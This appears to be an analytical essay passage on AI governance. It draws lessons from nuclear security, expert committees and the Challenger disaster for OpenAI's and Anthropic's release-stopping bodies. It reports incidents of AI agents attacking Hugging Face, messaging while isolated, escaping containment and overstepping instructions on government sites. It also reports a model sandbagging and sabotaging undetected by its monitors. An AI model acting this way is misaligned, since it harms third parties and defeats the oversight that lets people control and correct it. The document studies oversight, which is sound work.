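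Sagan was writing about guards at nuclear sites, and an invented example shows how his argument works. Suppose an outside thief tries to break in once, and each guard independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing him. Each guard also has a 1 per cent chance of being a thief, who always succeeds. With one guard, the site loses material 10.9 per cent of the time. A second guard cuts this to 3.0 per cent, but a third raises it to 3.1 per cent and a fourth to 4.0 per cent. A developer that gives more reviewers access to a model's weights faces a similar trade-off.

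Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* gives a real example. The United States kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could confirm whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the bomber had hit the radar and set off a bomb, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

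Researchers on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents, are more optimistic about redundancy. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can stop one. In an often-told case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the airborne planes to land ashore while the crew searched, and the next day they commended him.

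The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so their work can't show how many other organisations adopted the same habits and failed. But it is good evidence that overlapping checks can work if people practise constantly, see each other's work and can raise an alarm without fear. A flight-deck crew learns within seconds whether a landing was safe, while a committee that approves a few major releases a year gets much less practice and may never learn which of its approvals were mistakes.

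### Fear of a visible mistake

Committee members may also care how their own votes will look. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2013) gives the example of Posicor, a blood-pressure drug linked to more than 140 deaths. Newspapers singled out the FDA advisory committee members who had voted for it.

In their model, all the experts want to approve good products and reject bad ones. Approving a good product brings every member a gain W, and approving a bad one brings every member a loss C. The only complication is that members who voted for a bad product suffer an extra penalty K. An expert should then vote yes if

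W · P(decisive and good) − C · P(decisive and bad) > K · P(approved and bad)

Her vote decides the outcome only if the others are evenly split. Such splits become very rare as the committee grows, so the left side shrinks towards zero. The right side does not, because even the best available science is sometimes wrong.

Suppose a committee decides by majority whether to approve a product. For one member, casting the deciding yes vote is worth 100 on balance, but she incurs a personal penalty of 10 if she votes yes and the committee approves a product that turns out badly. If the chance of such an approval is 5 per cent, voting yes carries an expected penalty of 0.5. If each of the other members votes yes 70 per cent of the time, her vote is decisive 26 per cent of the time in a committee of five, so voting yes has an expected value of 26 before the penalty. In a committee of 101, that value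 falls to about 0.001, which is less than the expected penalty, so she should vote no even though she wants the product approved. The other members can reason the same way. Midjord and colleagues prove that a large enough committee almost always rejects the product, however small the penalty.

Real committees are much smaller than that, and the evidence from them is weak. In 174 FDA committee meetings with between 3 and 26 voting members, each additional member was associated with a drop of about 1.3 percentage points in the share of yes votes. The result was only marginally significant, and it weakened further when the researchers accounted for differences between committees.

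These mistakes are wrongful blocks, which can make people less safe. Rejecting a good drug can leave patients with a worse one, and blocking a software repair leaves the fault in place. The incentive can also favor approval. In Midjord, Rodríguez and Valasek (2017), *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs*, experts also suffer if they vote against a product that proves beneficial. People who are blamed mainly for delays have a similar reason to approve something that worries them.

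The 2013 model supports giving every member a veto, provided that members share their evidence first. When approval has to be unanimous, no member can protect her own record by leaving the others to approve a product, so everyone has a reason to be honest. Without that discussion, vetoes can block many safe projects, as in the earlier example, where seven independent reviewers stopped more than half of them. According to Midjord and Rodríguez Barraquer, rewarding members for correct votes is generally not enough. The size of the reward also has to depend on what the committee chose and whether it was right.

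### How NASA lost an objection

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, had built the boosters.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes four levels of review before Challenger's last flight. Contractors certified their own parts, then project managers at NASA centres, the shuttle programme manager and finally the head of space flight reviewed them. Officials followed this procedure, but the O-ring problem appeared nowhere in several inches of paperwork. Since 1982 NASA had listed the joint that the O-rings sealed as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After serious O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, NASA's Marshall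 centre placed a formal constraint on later launches. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row without the knowledge of officials at the two highest levels.

On the day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit, about −6°C. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. That evening, 34 people from Thiokol and Marshall took part in a conference call. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

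Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, and nobody spoke when a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

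Lund later testified that he normally had to prove the boosters were ready to fly, but that night he found himself trying to prove they would fail, and he couldn't.

The objection went no further up the chain. Around 11.30 p.m., Mulloy and his superior called the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, to discuss rough seas that might stop ships from recovering parts of the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, because they considered them a lower-level issue they had already resolved. Marshall's director heard about the dispute the next morning, but he was outside the formal launch chain and didn't pass it on. The head of space flight, the launch director, the director of the Kennedy launch centre and Aldrich all testified that they had not known Thiokol had objected.

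Another warning did reach Aldrich, but it was too vague to stop the launch. Representatives of Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told him they could not assure him it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch pad. NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal, and the Presidential Commission agreed that it was ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident, but Rockwell had expressed its doubts without taking responsibility for a delay.

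Everyone involved could blame someone else. Hardy relied on Thiokol to say no, Thiokol's managers gave way to an important customer, and officials higher up took silence for agreement. The spare O-ring also led to false confidence, much as Sagan would expect. Thiokol's managers argued that the second ring would seal if the first did not, although NASA had stopped counting on it as a backup more than three years earlier.

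The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident blamed poor communication and concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the popular story that managers knowingly overrode the engineers to keep to the schedule. She argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Every flight that came back with damaged O-rings seemed to show that the next one could tolerate such damage. The hierarchy helped hide the problem because each level passed only a summary to the one above.

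Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the accident well. O-rings in the main booster joints were damaged on one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen, including Challenger's last. Marshall's head of quality told the Presidential Commission that the pattern "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles the data. Nobody had assembled them, although this was part of his office's job. He also reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. The Commission's history of the joint partly supports Vaughan, since it describes managers who failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

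Her explanation is less convincing for the last half-hour, when Thiokol's managers abandoned their engineers' advice. Lund's testimony is fairly direct evidence that pressure from Marshall mattered. The remedy depends on the cause. Braver managers might resist a customer's pressure, but they would not notice a danger they had come to regard as normal. To catch such a danger, an organisation needs a fixed limit or a reviewer who has not spent years getting used to the problem.

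### A real check or a shared excuse

Challenger would probably have stayed on the ground that morning if Boisjoly had made the decision alone, and it would have flown if Mulloy had. The long review ended with Mulloy's answer but allowed NASA to treat it as the contractor's recommendation. The outcome depended on how the organisation connected the reviewers to the decision, and adding a thirty-fifth person to the call would probably not have helped.

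One person should be responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the authority to act on their judgment. Otherwise everyone can do a good job on one part, as many of the AI agents did, while nobody tests the parts together. This person doesn't need to make the final decision, but should not also be responsible for the schedule.

Each reviewer needs a task that nobody else will do. If six people read the same summary, any of them can skip it without anyone noticing, but if one has to rerun a test and another has to try to break the safeguard, a missing result is obvious. An organisation can also test its reviewers by hiding a known fault in a submission and seeing who finds it. Airports do this with baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If a board approves nearly everything, a company would learn far more about it from this kind of test than from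 its approval rate.

An objection should reach the final decision-maker in the objector's own words, even if someone lower down thinks it has been resolved. Each reviewer should have to answer yes or no, so that silence or a vague worry doesn't count as consent. Those who want to proceed should have to show that the step is safe, because a reviewer can rarely prove that an accident will happen.

Finally, a reviewer should have to give reasons for a yes as well as a no, and the organisation should judge those reasons by what she could have known at the time. If only one answer can damage her career, she will tend to give the other. All of this takes attention, and each reviewer gets less of it as the number of reviewers grows. A company may therefore be safer with two reviewers who have separate jobs than with six who all approve the same document.

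## What has OpenAI's safety committee done with its power to stop a release?

OpenAI has tried several ways of giving people outside its management the power to block a model's release. That power now belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a few directors of the charity that controls the company. The committee doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders know much more about its formal powers than about how it has used them.

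### A skipped approval and a reversed dismissal

An early check on releases was a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, then its largest investor. Each company needed the board's approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied his account and then confirmed it.

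According to the journalist Keach Hagey, nobody told OpenAI's own directors either. One of them heard about the test from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

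Microsoft ran the test in India before the joint board had a chance to refuse it. Although a Navy submarine can't start sea trials until officials have signed off on it, nothing prevented Microsoft from going ahead without the board's approval.

OpenAI's directors had the stronger power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Five days later OpenAI announced that he was coming back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

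A law firm hired by the new board concluded that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, though people often describe it as a fight over safety. Toner has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was at least part of the background. Either way, the directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out for even a week, because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

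A committee is unlikely to provoke a revolt by asking for another month of testing, but it might if it cancelled the company's most important product, and nobody knows what would happen then.

### From recommendations to a right of approval

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, about two weeks after the two leaders of its long-term safety team resigned. At first the committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member. That September, Altman left the committee and the company gave it more power. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names as chair Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora and was the only one of the four directors who fired Altman in 2023 to stay on the board; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole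 Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

Managers would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release. The committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. That wording didn't make clear whether the committee's four members could stop a release if the other directors disagreed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, studies a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, then advises management. The safety committee can review management's decision. Under its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. A committee could use such a document much as the Navy uses a written standard, because it lists beforehand what would count as failure.

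The committee's powers grew again in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In return, they obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, discusses each commitment.

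The safety committee belongs to the board of the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release. Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe all meetings of the company's board. The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

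The committee's formal powers are far stronger than anything OpenAI had in 2022. But the published terms mention both a right to approve and a power to halt, and only the right to approve lets the committee stop a release by not responding. OpenAI has not released the contract that would show which decisions need approval or said what it counts as "safety and security," so outsiders can't tell whether a large training run or a risky internal test needs the committee's consent.

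OpenAI last updated its own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework does not reflect that the committee now belongs to a separate charity, or that it can require safeguards.

### Two requests for a delay

The best evidence of how the committee has used its power is Kolter's own testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that models had also been delayed on many other occasions when it asked questions or wanted more data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

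In these two cases the committee apparently wanted to wait when management was ready to go ahead, so it has not simply approved every release. OpenAI released roughly a dozen significant models between September 2024 and the testimony, so the committee would have formally asked to wait on about one in six. An approval rate can't show how good a board is, as the banks' change boards illustrated, but a committee that sometimes asks for a delay is more reassuring than one that never does.

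Kolter did not say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the delays helped uncover a fault. One may be the open-weight model that OpenAI postponed in July 2025 to run more safety tests, but Altman did not mention the committee when he announced that delay.

The many informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, because engineers can use the time to fix a problem. But requests for more data are harder to count than refusals, and nobody has to explain them. If the committee mostly works through such requests, it has more influence than its formal record shows, but outsiders have very little to judge it by.

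The absence of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up anything they cared strongly about. In 2023 the directors discovered the limits of their power only when they used it on something that mattered to everyone. Kolter had some interest in making his committee look effective, but he was testifying in court and gave specific numbers.

His testimony came before the delays to OpenAI's Astra models and the slower rollout of GPT-5.6 in June, so the two requests can't include them. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) attributes the slower GPT-5.6 rollout to a request from the Trump administration.

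### What did the committee know before the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the hardest test of the arrangement so far, though it had nothing to do with a release. Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand, mostly from the company's disclosures and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or decided |
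|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which the company then patched |
| 7 July | The company resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
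| After 16 July | Staff realised that OpenAI's agents were behind an attack that Hugging Face had just made public |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation, so the committee will be reviewing an event it might have prevented.

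The advocacy groups argue that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to say now than it was in May, when the messages might have looked like another oddity in a large experiment. The decision of 7 July is harder to excuse because staff had by then linked suspicious activity to an evaluation, and agents had crashed a server three days earlier.

Ten days passed between the advice not to stop and the restart. That was enough time to consult a committee whose members can be reached at short notice, but one that waits for its regular meeting could easily have met too late.

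The members might also have accepted the staff's judgment, since they had no separate source of information. But an outsider can sometimes ask a useful question without better information. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's post of 1 September, adds that later tests suggest the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had not applied those safeguards to this internal work, and someone who asked on 27 June which safeguards were switched on might have discovered that.

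One OpenAI employee admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while", and a part-time committee that received every alarm would soon stop reading them. A fixed rule would work better than reporting every alarm. For instance, staff could be required to tell the chair within a day whenever an agent gets past its network restrictions, and to get the committee's agreement before resuming that kind of test. Such a rule would probably have stopped the evaluations before July, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it had one.

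On 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the attack, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described another problem with internal use. In a limited trial among employees, a model trained to work on tasks for long periods failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. Staff caught the problem and acted on it, but the missed failures are also a reason to doubt that a committee could rely on test results alone when it reviews a release.

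### Who held back Astra?

The next delays are much better documented, except for the committee's part in them. Astra, a new model OpenAI had been preparing for release, was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, among other things, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

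Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a longer list of delays. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

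The company restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so nobody outside the company can say how long the release was delayed.

The release warranted close scrutiny by an independent reviewer. OpenAI had good evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

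OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI's case for release relied on Astra being less likely to misbehave, but one of the methods for detecting misbehaviour had become less reliable. The company may have weighed these two changes correctly, but it designed the tests, built the safeguards and judged the results itself.

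OpenAI had also promised in its Preparedness Framework to set out the safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. As Not For Private Gain complains, the company instead worked them out after Astra had arrived. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. When the people who want to release a model are also writing the standard it has to meet, a reviewer has no fixed limit to hold them to. A separate committee is most useful in these circumstances, but OpenAI has published no account of what its committee thought.

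On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that OpenAI linked the pause to a separate event on 20 September in its incident report. OpenAI promised to resume only when confident that it had more safeguards, and said it expected to pause again. It did not say who would decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

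On 28 September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to OpenAI researchers' worries. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

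The only delays that anyone has publicly credited to the committee are those in Kolter's testimony. OpenAI's managers and researchers announced and explained all the delays from August onwards. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so for the August pause, and Jain did so for GPT-6.1. None of the four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September mentions the committee.

That silence doesn't prove the committee was uninvolved. Boards usually keep their discussions private, and Kolter had said the committee often causes delays just by asking for data. Still, if the committee had led any of these decisions, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so. The company was under pressure to show that its promises to the two states meant something, and an independent body stopping a model would have been the best evidence available.

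If management did make these decisions alone, the committee may be unnecessary, because managers stop dangerous work themselves. Or managers may stop sooner because they know the committee could stop them later, just as engineers may propose fewer unsafe projects when they expect strict reviewers. The timing doesn't strongly support either explanation. All the pauses came after a public scandal, while politicians and rivals were watching, and that might have been enough to make any management cautious. The committee would matter more in a quieter year, when a launch is late and nobody outside the company knows about the safety problem.

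Outside experts welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 but wanted to know more about how OpenAI had reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University calls it great news that a company will stop a release when safety tests fall short. He adds that such decisions need independent oversight and should not depend only on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but says OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

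### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can provide this oversight as it stands. All its members are part-time directors. The groups found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired staff for grantmaking and general operations. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and in September it still had no chief executive.

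The committee's directors have other jobs and rely on briefings from the people they are supposed to check, which is a serious weakness. Even an excellent part-time chair doesn't have time to rerun an evaluation. The US Navy's safety offices have their own engineers, who can inspect a weld without asking the shipyard's permission. The committee's directors are closer to the FAA officials who did not know how powerful Boeing's software had become.

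Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, added to the worry at the same trial. Asked whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the company does that research and "ensures safety", while the Foundation is a grantmaking organisation. This suggests that he thinks of safety mainly as the company's job, though his answer was about research, and it would be unfair to read it as giving up on oversight.

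The Foundation's and the company's boards also overlap almost completely. In September, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. A director who sits on both has to oversee decisions she may already have approved in her other role. OpenAI had promised to add a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026. In July it instead appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI's website features as a customer.

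The committee does well on one of the four tests of independence set out at the start, and poorly or unclearly on the others. Kolter's career is at a university and doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill. But he and his colleagues owe their seats to a board made up almost entirely of the company's directors, they get their information largely from management, and the company would supply any staff under an agreement that is not public. Nobody has said what would happen to the committee's contractual rights if OpenAI sold shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do.

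The critics' ratings are milder than their argument, though. Of the 20 commitments, they rate five as kept, eight as presumably kept, and the rest as partly met, uncertain or not yet due, except for three they call potentially broken. Those three include the duties to put the mission first on safety and to supply resources. The critics don't show that OpenAI has definitely broken any commitment. Much of their case is based on what the company has not disclosed, which is a fair complaint about accountability but weak evidence about what happens in the committee's meetings.

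### New members and new internal rules

The OpenAI Foundation has since answered part of the criticism by appointing Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, which seems to fulfil the promise of a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. This experience should help him judge whether a safety test measures what its designers think it does.

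His appointment also shows how few qualified reviewers there are. Christiano is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The Foundation says that in that role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. The committee therefore gains an expert partly by weakening another check. He is also another part-time member, and the announcement doesn't mention any staff to help him.

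OpenAI has also strengthened its internal rules. A model like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it, a check on internal deployment, where the July failure happened. When the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas the night before Challenger's launch it fell on the Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay.

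OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and says the new security requirements have caused great cost and delay to its research. The teams that receive the alerts work for the company, and nothing published so far requires them to tell the committee.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version of Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1. The day before, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. California negotiated many of the committee's powers, and its lawyers may now be able to question witnesses under oath about what OpenAI told the committee between 27 June and 7 July.

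## Who else can stop a frontier model, inside and outside the companies?

At Anthropic, another leading frontier developer, two people normally decide whether a model goes ahead: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's safety framework. The board usually learns of their decision afterwards.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, bases the process on a risk report that the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may train or deploy. They send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most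 of the directors.

The policy makes an exception for the argument that, although AI as a whole is dangerous, a developer's own model adds little danger because rivals' models pose much the same risk. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If it "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

An approval gate makes sense here, because a company under pressure will find it easy to believe that someone else would do the same thing anyway. But the policy doesn't say who judges whether that argument plays a major role. If the people writing the report do, they can avoid the gate by relying on the strength of their safeguards instead, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had changed their reasoning or only their wording.

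Timing also limits the gate, because risk reports don't come out with each release. Between reports, Anthropic can release a much more capable model if it publishes an analysis of that model's risks. If Anthropic concludes that a model used only inside the company poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In the next risk report, Anthropic then reviews whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve such decisions when they are made, but the policy doesn't require approval from the board or the Trust.

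A lot therefore depends on the officer, who also proposes changes to the policy and interprets it when it is unclear. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them. The Basel Committee wants a bank's board to do all three for its chief risk officer.

Other employees provide some protection. At least 200 of them receive the complete report, staff can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must also go to a board member. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The employees who receive the report have no vote, but OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees have considerable power when they threaten to leave together.

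### Can the Long-Term Benefit Trust stop anything?

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, with no financial interest in the company, who can elect and remove directors. Their power comes from a special class of shares. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), these shares at first let the trustees choose one of five directors, and would later let them choose a majority. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers.

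Unless a report relies heavily on marginal risk, the Trust can't stop a release directly. It would have to persuade the directors it elected that they should overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and replace any directors who refused. That could take weeks, while the company can release a model in a day.

Even that route was uncertain in October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists seven board seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Preferred shareholders had elected a third. The Trust was entitled to fill the other four seats but had left one empty. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three about a release, the chief executive would have broken the tie.

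*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic has never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders dislike. However, Anthropic's charter requires the Trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock, and the writer loops found no clause in the charter that lets shareholders override the Trust. But loops presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust under a separate agreement, which was not public at the time.

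Anthropic's IPO in November changed who could use such a power. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, now control 50.1 per cent of the votes through a company that owns a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). This majority applies to general shareholder matters, but the Trust still elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

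If the founders' share counts in a vote on the Trust's future, other investors can't abolish the Trust without them. The founders couldn't abolish it alone either if the vote required more than a simple majority. With a 75 per cent threshold, for instance, they would need about half of the remaining votes. The flotation has probably made the Trust safer from investors who want faster growth, but more dependent on the goodwill of the founders, one of whom it is supposed to check.

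The Trust has used its power to appoint directors. Its choices include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Nobody knows whether those directors would stop a profitable model against Amodei's wishes, or whether they could enforce that decision. OpenAI's directors had a clearer legal right to remove their chief executive, but they could not keep him out.

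### What Anthropic held back in November

Amodei (2026) disclosed several delays on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Some press reports conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the relevant passages but begins by describing a six-week delay to a model's release, when the six weeks applied to training.

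Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

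Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. The passages Johnson quotes don't give a fixed length for either delay. The three decisions cover training, internal deployment and public release.

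Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Who made these decisions is less clear. Amodei wrote "we recently decided" about training, and also used "we" for the pause in releases and the limits on internal use. Under the company's policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on development and deployment, so they probably approved all three. Nobody has publicly credited the board or the Trust with any of them. As with OpenAI's delays from August onwards, management seems to have stopped its own work.

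Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic maintained it throughout a period of rapid progress. In the same model, this delayed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These forecasts are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the training-delay estimate is slightly too low.

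Anthropic took the delay mainly to improve security, so it should be judged by whether security improved rather than by days of lost progress. If thieves could have stolen the next model in December but can't in January, the six weeks were worthwhile. Outsiders can't yet tell whether security has improved. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered if Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and planned to use its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Someone with access to the company's training schedule could quickly find out.

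### Committees at four other companies

In the safety frameworks they published in 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI left decisions about stopping a model to their own staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published that December, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. None scored above 35 per cent overall. A company that adopted every good practice found in the others' frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. Nearly all of them left out how capable a model would have to be before they paused its development, so their committees had no fixed limit to enforce.

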